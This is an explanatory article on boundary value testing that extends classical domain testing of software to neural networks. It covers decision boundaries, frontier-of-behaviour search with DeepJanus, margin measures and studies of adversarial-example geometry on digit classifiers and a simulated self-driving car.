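# Boundary Value Testing of Neural Networks: Searching for Decision Boundaries and Frontiers of Behaviour

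## Boundary values in ordinary software and in neural networks

In boundary value testing, a tester picks inputs at the edges where a program's behaviour should change, such as the lowest age that a form accepts, because programmers make many of their mistakes there. In ordinary software, those edges usually come from a specification, which describes what the program should do. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples, and nobody has written down where one behaviour should change to another, so test generators have to search for the edges. An edge that a generator reports may not exist outside that generator, and it may not lie where the network fails in actual use.

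### An age check

Suppose a function accepts applicants aged 18 to 65 and rejects everyone else. A tester could run it on every plausible age, but exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. A single 32-bit integer already has over four billion possible values, as Akbarova (2026) notes in *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries*. Kaner, in *Teaching Domain Testing*, describes the usual remedy as stratified sampling, in which testers divide the inputs into groups and draw a few from each.

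Equivalence partitioning is the simplest version. The tester forms groups that the program should treat alike, here the under-18s, the people from 18 to 65 and the over-65s, and tries one value from each, say 10, 40 and 80. Boundary value analysis takes the values on either side of each limit instead: 17 and 18, then 65 and 66. (A more cautious variant adds 19 and 64.) Here is what each set of ages catches when the programmer slips:

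| Slip in the code | Ages 10, 40, 80 | Ages 17, 18, 65, 66 |
|---|---|---|
| `age > 18` in place of `age >= 18` | missed | caught at 18 |
| upper limit typed as 56 | missed | caught at 65 |
| "accept" and "reject" swapped | caught | caught |
| a stray line rejects age 30 | missed | missed |

Testing boundary values assumes that mistakes are most likely near the boundaries. As the last row shows, these tests miss a mistake in the middle of a group.

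### The fault model

The case for testing near boundaries rests on a distinction between computation faults and domain faults, which Hierons sets out in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*. A computation fault applies the wrong function to a whole group of inputs, so almost any input in the group will expose it, and one test per group is enough. A domain fault puts the border between two groups in the wrong place, so the program mishandles only the inputs between the correct border and the coded one. Testers have the best chance of finding those inputs if they sample right beside the expected border.

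Lee White and Edward Cohen worked this out in 1980 under the name domain testing. *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983) reprints a version that White and Cohen wrote with Steven Zeil. They define a domain as the set of inputs that send a program down one path through its code. Each border of a domain comes from a comparison along that path, so a coding error in the comparison shifts the border.

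Suppose a lender's program approves anyone whose income plus savings reaches 1,000. On a graph of the two inputs, the border is a straight line. The tester runs two ON points, which lie on the line, such as (200, 800) and (800, 200), and one OFF point between them, just on the refusing side, such as (500, 499). If all three outputs are correct, the correct line must pass between the ON points and the OFF point. Any remaining shift along that stretch is then smaller than ε, the OFF point's distance from the line, which the tester can make as small as the number format allows. The number of test points needed for a domain grows only linearly with the number of inputs and the number of comparisons on the path.

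That is a real guarantee, which is rare in testing, but White, Cohen and Zeil needed six assumptions to get it:

- No test comes out right by accident.
- The program does not lack a required condition altogether.
- Each border comes from one simple comparison.
- Neighbouring domains compute different functions.
- The coded border and the correct one are both straight.
- The inputs are continuous.

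They also assume an oracle, meaning a person or mechanism that can decide whether any given output is correct.

The assumption about accidents can easily fail. Hierons gives the example of a utility bill on which a customer who buys at least *b* units of water gets 20% off electricity. A tester might check that border with *b* units of water and no electricity. With no electricity charge to discount, both formulas produce the same bill, so the test passes no matter how far above *b* the programmer mistakenly set the border. To reveal the fault, a test input must be near the border and the two formulas must give different results for it.

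*Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) reports mixed evidence on whether boundary value testing works in practice. Early studies questioned whether partitioning and boundary values beat random inputs, but later ones found that boundary values could detect more faults than either random testing or equivalence partitioning. Industry has adopted the technique anyway. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lists "analysis of boundary values" in part 6 among the methods for deriving software unit tests. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, a general standard on test techniques, classifies boundary value analysis as a specification-based technique. Relying on a specification is the first difficulty in applying the technique to neural networks.

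### Finding borders without a specification

Ordinary software often lacks a usable specification too. Dobslaw and his co-authors point out that most non-trivial specifications are incomplete, vague or implicit, and that textbook boundary value analysis assumes the groups can be read from the specification. For several years, researchers have worked on finding the borders by running the program instead.

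The main tool is the program derivative, which Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, modelled on the derivative in calculus. For a program *P* and two inputs *a* and *b*, it divides the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs:

$$PD(a,b) = \frac{d_o(P(a),\,P(b))}{d_i(a,b)}$$

Strictly, they use the name only for an input and its nearest neighbour, and call the general ratio a difference quotient. Later papers drop the distinction. In the age check, let the output distance be 1 when the two results differ and 0 when they match. Ages 17 and 18 then score 1/1 = 1. Ages 10 and 40 also get different results but are 30 years apart, so they score 1/30, or about 0.03. Ages 30 and 31 get the same result, so they score 0. A search over neighbouring ages would find peaks between 17 and 18 and between 65 and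 66 without anyone reading the code or the specification.

If the code contains the first slip from the table and tests `age > 18`, the peak moves to 18/19 and still scores exactly 1, so the score does not reveal the error. Dobslaw and his co-authors distinguish the actual boundary, where the implementation changes its behaviour, from the expected boundary, where it should, and describe testing as comparing the two. They call the search for candidate boundaries "boundary value exploration" and leave a human to judge each candidate.

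They tried it on the date library of the Julia programming language. Julia reports 31 December of the year 252522163911149 as the largest possible date, but the library also accepts the following day. When they entered the same day and month one year later, the library raised no error and returned a date whose day was the 28th. This is a strange boundary in a well-tested library, though they acknowledge that there may be practical reasons for it, such as performance.

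The method depends heavily on the choice of distance. Feldt and Dobslaw propose a compression distance as the default, which treats two pieces of data as close if they compress well together and so works on any data type. AutoBVA, the first fully automated tool for boundary value exploration, measures the distance between outputs much more crudely, as the difference in the length of their printed text. On the age check, this measure would miss both borders, because "accept" and "reject" both have six letters and the output distance would always be zero.

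*Automated black-box boundary value detection* reports that AutoBVA found boundary candidates in over 70% of 613 functions from Julia's base library. A candidate is only a place where the output changes, so this figure doesn't measure how many bugs the tool found.

AutoBVA also tends to return many versions of the same sharpest border. *SETBVE*, by Akbarova, Dobslaw and Gomes, addresses this with quality-diversity search, a kind of optimisation that collects many good solutions of different types instead of a single best one. It keeps a grid in which each cell stands for a type of input pair, defined by features such as how many of the two inputs raise an error and how long the inputs are. Each cell stores only the pair with the highest derivative found so far. One component fills the grid by random sampling, another mutates the stored pairs to reach empty cells, and a third searches for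 further pairs alongside the borders already found.

In ten-minute runs on a function that validates dates, AutoBVA reached about 5% of the cells in which any method had found a strong pair, while SETBVE reached about 80%. However, SETBVE's pairs were much less sharp, averaging roughly a quarter of the best derivative known for their cell, against 96% for AutoBVA's. The coverage comparison also favours SETBVE somewhat, because its designers chose the grid and AutoBVA is not designed to fill it. Still, Akbarova and colleagues report that AutoBVA typically stops improving after 30 seconds, while SETBVE keeps improving for the full 600. They also report finding boundaries that AutoBVA had missed.

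Surprisingly, sampling alone, without mutation, covered the most cells on the date function. The sampler drew numbers of widely varying size. When the researchers instead drew 64-bit integers uniformly at random, they found no strong pairs for that function, presumably because nearly all such integers are too large to appear in a date. Even for a function that takes only three integers, the way a generator samples its inputs determines which boundaries it can find.

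Akbarova has since extended the approach to non-numeric inputs by having a language model write the search strategies. Her thesis covers only single functions and explicitly excludes fault detection. This line of work shows that automated search can find many borders, but it leaves open, even for ordinary software, how many of them contain a fault.

### What a neural network changes

The simplest network in this field classifies handwritten digits. MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, split into 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network trained on it is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, here the digits 0 to 9. It computes a raw score for each class. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives ten positive numbers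 that add up to 1. If the raw scores are 3.0 for "4" and 2.9 for "9", and the other classes add almost nothing to the total, the softmax scores are about 0.52 and 0.48. Training does not guarantee that these scores are accurate probabilities, so a class with a score of 0.9 may not be correct nine times out of ten.

The inputs at which the top two classes score equally form the decision boundary. The image in the example is close to this boundary, at least by score. Neural networks therefore have real boundaries, as the classical theory assumes, but almost nothing else in that theory holds for them.

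A digit classifier has no expected boundary to compare its actual boundary with. The age check has a rule that mentions 18, but no one can state which arrangements of 784 pixel values separate a 4 from a 9. People can look at a single image and name the digit, which gives the correct answer for that image but doesn't show where the boundary should be.

The fault model behind boundary testing also doesn't fit neural networks. In White and Cohen's model, a programmer intends one border and codes another. A network has no hand-written comparison to get wrong. A standard digit classifier runs the same arithmetic on every image, and its training determines where the border falls. The border may be poorly placed where training examples were scarce or misleading, but this doesn't happen the way a programmer confuses `>` with `>=`, so the earlier evidence that software faults cluster at borders doesn't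 automatically apply to networks. Researchers have to measure whether a network's failures in use cluster there.

The size of the input space is another difficulty. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are about 10<sup>1888</sup> possible MNIST images, and these are tiny compared with a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values. Linear growth in the number of test points seems manageable for a function of two numbers, but much less so for images. The guarantee also requires straight borders, and White, Cohen and Zeil warned that curved ones may require an inordinate number of tests.

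Ages come in order, so 18 follows 17, but images have no natural next value. Hierons says that a tester needs at least an ordering of the inputs, and ideally a distance between them, to define a boundary. Distances between images are easy to define, but they conflict with each other and with human judgement. Shifting a digit sideways by two pixels produces a large pixel-by-pixel difference, though a person sees the same digit. Changing a few pixels in the gap at the top of a 4 produces a small difference, but a person may then see a 9.

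This undermines the program derivative in a less obvious way. With whole-number ages, different inputs are at least 1 apart, which limits how large the derivative can get. With images, a search can take any pair that straddles the decision boundary, try the image halfway between them, keep the half that still straddles it, and repeat. If the output distance counts only whether the labels differ, each halving doubles the derivative until the pixel format allows no finer step. A high value then mostly means that the search ran for long enough, so it gives no reason to prefer one part of the boundary over another.

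Finally, a network produces an output even when the input is meaningless. The date library can reject the 32nd of January, and many of the borders that AutoBVA and SETBVE report lie between a valid result and an error. An MNIST classifier has no error output. Its ten scores add up to 1 even for a photograph of a shoe or pure static, and one digit has to score highest. A large share of the decision boundary therefore runs through images that no person would call a digit. Someone has to define the validity domain, the set of inputs the system is required to handle, before a border there can count as a finding.

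### Searching for borders, and two common test subjects

In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) criticize existing generators for relying on untargeted, random perturbations. The input space is so large that a generator needs some guidance. Most start from a seed, an existing input such as a test image whose correct label is already known. The seed's label also serves as an oracle for the new input, so nobody has to label it. If the generator changes an image of a 5 only slightly, it assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the result is still a 5, and counts any other output as a failure.

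The generator usually uses evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidate inputs and gives each one a fitness, a number for how promising it is. For a seed showing a 5, the fitness might be the softmax score of "5" minus the highest score of any other class, with lower values better. Each round, the generator makes small random changes to the candidates (mutation), sometimes combines two of them (crossover), runs the network on the results and keeps the fittest. Over many rounds this difference shrinks towards zero, and when it turns negative the search has crossed the decision boundary. The search requires only the ability to run the network and read its scores, without access to its internals.

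Many experiments test both the MNIST classifier and a car in BeamNG, a driving simulator that models vehicle physics in detail. The car's network takes images from a camera on the simulated car and outputs a steering angle. It was trained to imitate recorded driving. The system under test includes the car as well as the network, and one steering error may do no harm if the next few outputs correct it. Each test input is a whole road, which the simulator builds and the car drives. The test fails if the car leaves its lane. This oracle is better than the one for digits because the simulator can measure the car's position directly.

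For the steering network, a tester can look for the frontier of behaviours, the edge of the region of roads on which the car stays in its lane. The network has no classes, so it has no decision boundary in the sense above. Such edges also matter to engineers who work with other physical machinery. *An industrial experience report on applying search based boundary input generation* (2026) concerns software-controlled physical systems, in which small variations in operating conditions can cause large deviations in performance. A computer can classify thousands of digits in the time the simulated car needs to drive one road, so a search on BeamNG can try far fewer inputs.

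## Deciding which boundary to look for and how to measure nearness

A tester has to decide what counts as a boundary before searching for one. The word has at least four meanings in work on testing neural networks, and a tester can easily find one kind of boundary and report it as another.

### Four boundaries between a "5" and a "6"

Imagine eleven images, numbered 0 to 10, in which a handwritten 5 gradually closes its lower loop until it is a 6. People read frames 0 to 5 as a 5 and frames 8 to 10 as a 6, and they can't agree on frames 6 and 7. Three networks classify the same frames:

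| Frames | People | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4–5 | 5 | **6** | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | unreadable | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | unreadable | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 8–9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **5** |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The decision boundary, where a network's top two classes score equally, lies between frames 3 and 4 for network A, between 6 and 7 for B, and between 9 and 10 for C.

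The true boundary between the classes depends instead on how people would label the images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define an oracle that assigns every image its correct class or, if nobody could label it, a "garbage class". The true boundary is where the oracle's answer changes from one class to another, and the edge of the validity domain is where it changes from a class to garbage. In this sequence the validity domain ends after frame 5 and resumes at frame 8, so the true boundary is a gap two frames wide.

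A fault is a valid image on which the network and the oracle disagree. The faults (in bold) lie between the decision boundary and the true boundary. Like the other networks, Network B has a decision boundary, but it has no faults.

The fourth boundary is the frontier of behaviours, which *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes as a set of pairs of similar inputs, one handled correctly and one not. For network A, frames 3 and 4 form such a pair, and the frontier coincides with the decision boundary. Riccio and Tonella consider a system good enough if its frontier lies entirely outside the validity domain, a standard that network B meets on this sequence. For example, a classifier might misread a 5 only once the digit is unrecognisable or looks just like a 6.

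A generator that starts from frame 0 and keeps "5" as the expected label would count network C's outputs on frames 8 and 9 as correct, because they are still "5". It would then report frame 10 as the failure, although that is the first "6" the network classifies correctly.

Real networks do behave like C. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and networks trained to resist small changes still output "3". They also tested a network proven to keep its original label for 87% of test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they edited images by hand within that limit, the network agreed with people on only 12% of the results. The proof was sound, but it only guaranteed that the network's decision boundary was far from the original images, and the true boundary was closer. A change of 0.4 per pixel is large, though, and at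 0.3 people changed their label for only about a quarter of the hand-edited images.

For the steering network, only the frontier and the edge of the validity domain apply. Riccio and Tonella take the edge from American highway design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour, the speed of their simulated car. If the car leaves its lane on a tighter bend, it has not broken a requirement.

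### Margins, pairs and lane edges

For classifiers, the usual measure of nearness is the margin, the same score difference that guided the evolutionary search described earlier:

$$\text{margin}(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)$$

Here $y$ is the expected class and $p_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$, normally after softmax. The margin is positive when the network outputs the expected class, so if the expected class is wrong, the margin is wrong too. For example, with "5" as the expected class, network C has a positive margin at frame 8.

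Weißl and colleagues look for equal scores between two classes, ideally 0.5 each. The 0.5 matters because two classes can tie at 0.1 while a third scores 0.8, and then the image isn't on the decision boundary. Two classes can also tie for first place at 0.15, with the other eight at about 0.09 each. That image is on the decision boundary, but it probably doesn't look much like a digit.

A small margin doesn't necessarily mean a small distance to the decision boundary, because the margin can change while the distance stays the same. The earlier raw scores of 3.0 and 2.9 give softmax scores of 0.525 and 0.475, and so a margin of 0.05. If every raw score that the network produces is multiplied by ten, the order of the classes stays the same for every image, so the boundary doesn't move, but the margin rises to 0.46.

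Comparing raw scores within one network avoids the distortion from softmax, but the distance to the boundary still depends on how steeply the scores change. If the gap between two raw scores is 2 and closes at a rate of 20 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 0.1 units away. If the gap is only 0.5 but closes at a rate of 0.5 per unit, the boundary is about 1 unit away.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how well the raw-score margin agrees with the distance to the nearest boundary point that an attack could find. They compared the two for 10,000 test images, using 32 adversarially trained classifiers. Adversarial training includes adversarial examples in the training data, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. The classifiers worked on either CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes,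 or its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100.

In 30 of the 32 networks, the two measures ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.85. The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. At 0.85, if you pick two images at random, the one with the smaller margin is also closer to the boundary about 92% of the time. At 0.28, this falls to 64%, which isn't much better than chance. You can't identify the networks with low correlations by their accuracy, since the one at 0.43 was the most accurate of the CIFAR-10 group. These results also don't apply to ordinary networks, which Ngnawé and colleagues left out because nearly all images are close to the boundary in those networks.

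The obvious measure for a frontier pair is the distance between its two members. For digits, Riccio and Tonella use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. For roads, they use an edit distance, based on the changes needed to turn one sequence of bends into the other. A short distance locates the change in behaviour precisely, but a search can keep halving the distance even where neither image is readable.

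Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what people see. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) show a ship that could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, and a horse that is still clearly a horse after a slightly larger change of length 1.2. A better distance formula is unlikely to solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying perfectly, because you could then label any image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

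For driving, Riccio and Tonella use the smallest remaining distance to the lane edge:

$$\min_t \left( \frac{w}{2} - d_t \right)$$

where $w$ is the width of the lane and $d_t$ is the distance from the car's centre of mass to the middle of the lane at time $t$. If the lane is 4 metres wide and the car strays at most 1.5 metres from the middle, the result is 0.5 metres. This looks safe, but a car 1.8 metres wide would already have 0.4 metres of its body over the line. The measure also describes what the car did on one road, without indicating how much the road would have to change to cause a failure. A car could take a bend with a metre to spare and still leave the lane when the bend is slightly tighter.

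### Why almost every image is near a boundary

Consider a linear classifier, for which the gap between two raw scores is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so that the decision boundary is flat. Take a correctly classified image at distance $D$ from the boundary and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $s$, however many pixels there are. The error rate $m$ is the chance that it exceeds $D$:

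$$m = \Phi(-D/s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.1$ and $m = 1\%$, $\Phi^{-1}(m)$ is about −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The noise as a whole is much longer than that. Each of the $d$ input values adds about $s^2$ to its squared length, so its typical length is $s\sqrt{d}$:

| Input | Values ($d$) | Distance to boundary | Typical noise length |
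|---|---|---|---|
| Three-value toy input | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| 224-by-224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 0.23 | 38.8 |

If a network still classifies a digit correctly after 99% of random changes of length 2.8, some change of length 0.23, about a twelfth as long, will still cause an error. Spread evenly over the image's 784 pixels, that change is about two grey levels per pixel, which nobody would notice.

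Random noise is also very unlikely to find that error. Noise with a typical length of 0.5, more than twice the distance to the boundary, would cross it less than once in 10<sup>38</sup> attempts. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) extends this result beyond the simple case and finds that the number of random samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of input values, even for a highly vulnerable image. A network can therefore look very stable in a random test even when a guided search finds a failure close to every image.

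*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived the $\sqrt{d}$ gap for linear classifiers before anyone had tested it widely on networks. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the result to boundaries with small curvature. It also considers searches confined to $m$ randomly chosen directions (here $m$ is a count, not an error rate). In such a search, the nearest boundary appears about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times further away than it is, which is a factor of 4 for 49 directions out of 784. A generator that only moves a few control points is also confined to a few directions, although they are not random, so the boundary it reports may be much further away than the closest one.

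### What measurements on real networks found

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested whether the linear formula describes real networks, using ones trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with an attack that follows the network's gradients, the rates at which its scores change with each pixel.

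Most images fell close to the linear prediction. Ford and colleagues conclude that nearby errors are about where one would expect given the errors in noise, so pockets or spikes in the boundary aren't needed to explain them. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit least well, with boundaries further away than predicted.

The formula is less reliable for individual images. With one photograph of a panda, noise of size 0.08 made the network output "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, from which the formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at a chosen wrong class found an error at 0.189, fairly close to the prediction. An attack that could end in any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

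Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ around an image causes errors at a rate $m$ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of an error. The bound doesn't cover the clean image, whose distance still has to be measured. These results assume that noise never changes the correct label. One adversarially trained MNIST digit classifier resisted small changes better but did no better in noise, so the linear approximation fails for it.

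Later studies looked at the boundary's shape in more directions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows two-dimensional slices around a single image. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is far from the image. In slices along chosen directions, it can be strongly curved or almost flat, so a plot of the boundary depends heavily on the choice of slice.

For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions, all at right angles to each other. For an ordinary network, accuracy fell from 95% to 51% when they moved the images by 0.1 in the closest direction, and to 2% at 0.25. In the tenth-closest direction, a move of 0.25 still cut accuracy to about 10%. The boundary tended to stay close between these directions too, which counts against the older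 idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. However, they could only count directions in which moving the image reached the boundary before its pixels went out of range, and for the ordinary network this could be as few as 40% of the directions sampled.

Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. The same move of 0.25 left that network with 80% accuracy. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or test accuracy did, so two networks with similar test scores can have very different boundaries. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) estimates the size of the whole boundary from the volume of a thin tube around it. This measures the network's complexity but doesn't identify which part of the boundary a tester should examine.

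### Robustness testing and generalisation testing

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) distinguishes two goals of testing, robustness and generalisation. Robustness testing changes an input without changing its meaning and checks whether the network still handles it correctly. Generalisation testing, in which the paper includes boundary testing, looks for new valid inputs. The two goals lead to different boundaries, and improving a network on one doesn't necessarily improve it on the other.

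The clearest evidence comes from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018). They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, using known settings for position, slant, size and rotation. They then attacked classifiers either by changing pixels freely, by up to 0.3 each, or by changing only the settings, so that every result was still a properly drawn letter. The properly drawn letter closest to each pixel-altered image was almost always the original, which means the pixel changes were nearly at right angles to the set of properly drawn letters.

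Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more training data, test error fell and attacks on the settings succeeded less often, but pixel attacks worked about as well as before, except on adversarially trained networks. The link between test error and attacks on valid images was weaker for small pictures of clothing, where they had to approximate the set of real images with a generative model.

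Riccio and Tonella found something similar with test generators. They trained one digit classifier to 99.1% accuracy and another to 84.3%. DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels, found failures at about the same average distance from a reference digit for both classifiers (9.9 and 10.0). A search that reshaped the pen strokes found failures slightly farther away for the better classifier (10.6) than for the worse one (10.3), and the difference was statistically significant.

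A tester worried about camera noise or deliberate tampering should search in pixel space and report how far away the boundary is. Counting boundary inputs would not be very informative, because almost every image has one nearby. The allowed change must be small enough that the correct label stays the same, or the test will favour networks like C that don't respond to real differences. A tester worried about unfamiliar handwriting or roads should vary the strokes or bends and measure distance by how much those features change. Such changes can turn a 5 into a 6 or a scribble, so people need to check the results before anyone counts them as failures.

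## Searching for frontier pairs with a hand-built input model

The search that reshaped pen strokes in that comparison was DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella built to sample the frontier of behaviours. It looks for frontier pairs instead of single failures, because a single failure can be an extreme input that nobody cares about. They argue that a failing input is more likely to be valid if the system handles a close neighbour correctly.

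Part of the motivation for searching for frontier pairs is ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving. It requires engineers to identify unsafe situations and show that these are sufficiently implausible. Frontier pairs give the engineers concrete cases to check.

### Control points instead of pixels

DeepJanus edits an input model, a compact description from which it can rebuild the input, instead of editing pixels directly. For digits, the program Potrace converts the MNIST image into a chain of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that set how it bends. Moving one point reshapes part of the stroke but keeps it smooth. DeepJanus then draws the curves back onto the 28-by-28 grid to give the classifier a greyscale image.

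For roads, the input model is a list of points along the centre line, joined by a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through its control points. Everything else stays fixed: two lanes of constant width, flat asphalt, green grass and a clear day. The search can therefore find failures caused by a bend, but not by fog or worn paint.

Someone has to build such a model for each kind of input. *DeepHyperion*, a later generator, reuses these two models, but Weißl and colleagues could not run DeepJanus on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because no suitable input model exists for such rich photographs. They did run it on photographed house numbers. DeepJanus can only mutate a digit whose traced curves contain certain patterns, and it wastes time when they are missing. On average, 15,000 steps took 4 seconds on MNIST and 105 seconds on house numbers, and people saw the original digit in only a third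 of the resulting house-number images.

### Scoring a pair

DeepJanus evolves a population of pairs. To create one, it takes a seed that the system handles correctly, copies it twice and mutates one of the copies. Each pair $x$, with members $m_1$ and $m_2$, then gets two scores. The first should be as high as possible:

$$f_1(x) = \text{spars}(x, A) - k \cdot \text{dist}(m_1, m_2)$$

The archive $A$ holds the frontier pairs DeepJanus has found so far. The sparseness, $\text{spars}(x,A)$, is the distance from the pair $x$ to the nearest pair in the archive. The second term penalises pairs whose members are far apart, and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. Riccio and Tonella added sparseness after early runs got stuck on a tiny portion of the frontier.

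The second score should be as low as possible:

$$f_2(x) = \begin{cases} \text{eval}(m_1)\cdot\text{eval}(m_2) & \text{if this is positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Eval is the margin for a digit and the car's smallest remaining distance to the lane edge for a road. Both are positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it fails, so the product is negative when the pair straddles the frontier. If both members fail, the product is positive again. For example, margins of −0.3 and −0.2 give 0.06, the same as 0.3 and 0.2. The search therefore also moves a pair back towards the frontier when both members fail.

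A pair can do well on one score and badly on the other, so DeepJanus ranks pairs with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with several goals. One pair dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. NSGA-II ranks pairs that no other pair dominates first, and it breaks ties in favor of pairs with fewer others close to them in score.

### One pair, step by step

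Here is how a pair made from a "5" might develop if the archive already holds one other pair. The margins and distances are invented, but $k = 0.1$ is the value Riccio and Tonella used for digits.

| Stage | Margins | $f_2$ | Distance within pair | Distance to nearest archived pair | $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New pair | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.95 |
| 2. Several mutations later | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 6.05 |
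| 3. One more mutation | 0.60, −0.10 | −1 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 6.10 |
| 4. A later descendant | 0.08, −0.05 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.12 |

Each mutation picks one member of the pair and moves one of its points by a random amount. At stage 3 the classifier gets one member right and the other wrong, so the pair is on the frontier and becomes a candidate for the archive. DeepJanus admits a candidate if its distance from the nearest archived pair exceeds a threshold, $t_a$, which was 4 for digits. This pair is 6.3 away, so DeepJanus adds it to the archive.

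The descendant at stage 4 is only 1.2 away from the stage 3 pair, which is too close for DeepJanus to keep both. It keeps the pair whose members are closer together, so the descendant, whose members are 0.8 apart, replaces its ancestor, whose members are 2.0 apart.

The fitness scores alone would have favoured the ancestor. Every pair that straddles the boundary gets the same $f_2$ of −1, however close to the boundary it is. With $k = 0.1$, moving a pair 1 unit further from the archive offsets an extra 10 units of distance between its members. The scores therefore mostly spread the pairs out, and competition for archive places is largely what brings the members of each pair closer together.

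After each mutation, DeepJanus checks the result. A road must have different start and end points, fit inside a square of fixed size and not cross itself. The rebuilt input must also differ from its parent and from the other member of the pair. If a check fails, DeepJanus mutates again until it gets an acceptable input.

To escape dead ends, DeepJanus also replaces some of the most dominated pairs in each round with new ones, a step Riccio and Tonella call repopulation. It creates the new pairs from seeds that have not yet produced an archived pair, or from random seeds if every seed has.

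### A good and a poor version of each system

To find out whether the frontier reflects a system's quality, Riccio and Tonella trained a good and a poor version of each system. The digit classifiers are the two from the earlier comparison, with 99.11% and 84.34% test accuracy. They had the same architecture and training images, but the poor one was trained with a much lower learning rate. The poor driving network learned from a single road shaped like a sine wave. The good one also learned from 30 more varied roads.

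To judge the digits, they ran DeepJanus on each class and selected 90 misclassified images per classifier, spread across the classes and across distances from a standard digit. Twenty crowdworkers then named the digits. To judge the roads, they measured the tightest bend and compared it with the 47-foot guideline.

| | Good classifier | Poor classifier | Good driver | Poor driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
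| Failing frontier inputs judged valid | 69 of 90 (77%) | 82 of 90 (91%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) | 56 of 229 (24%) |
| Inner radius | 10.58 | 10.28 | 55.97 | 52.85 |
| Outer radius | 10.60 | 10.33 | 57.24 | 55.57 |

(The next subsection explains the radii.)

The good classifier fails Riccio and Tonella's test, because people could read about three quarters of its frontier digits as intended. The fraction of valid frontier images is also a weak indicator of a classifier's quality, because the poor classifier made about 18 times as many errors on the ordinary test set but its fraction was only 14 percentage points higher.

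People found the images on the good classifier's frontier harder to recognise. On a confidence scale from −2 to 2, they averaged 0.46 on its valid images and 1.52 on the poor classifier's. In each comparison of a second survey, two people saw one image from each frontier. Riccio and Tonella report that both chose the poor classifier's image as easier to recognise in 77% of the comparisons, and both chose the good classifier's in 4%. For roads, the figures were 79% and 9%.

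The count of valid digits has two weaknesses. Only one person labelled each image, so a single careless answer can put an image in the wrong category. An image also counts as valid only if that person named the seed's digit, so if a search turns a 5 into a clear 6, the image is counted as invalid, just as a scribble would be.

The road result looks much stronger. The good driver's only failure on a valid road came on a bend whose radius was just 0.37 feet above the guideline. The poor driver was trained on a sine-wave road whose bends tighten to a radius of 10 metres (about 33 feet), well below the guideline, yet it left its lane on 56 roads whose tightest bends averaged 49 feet. Tightness alone can't explain those failures, so the unfamiliar shape of the roads was probably part of the problem.

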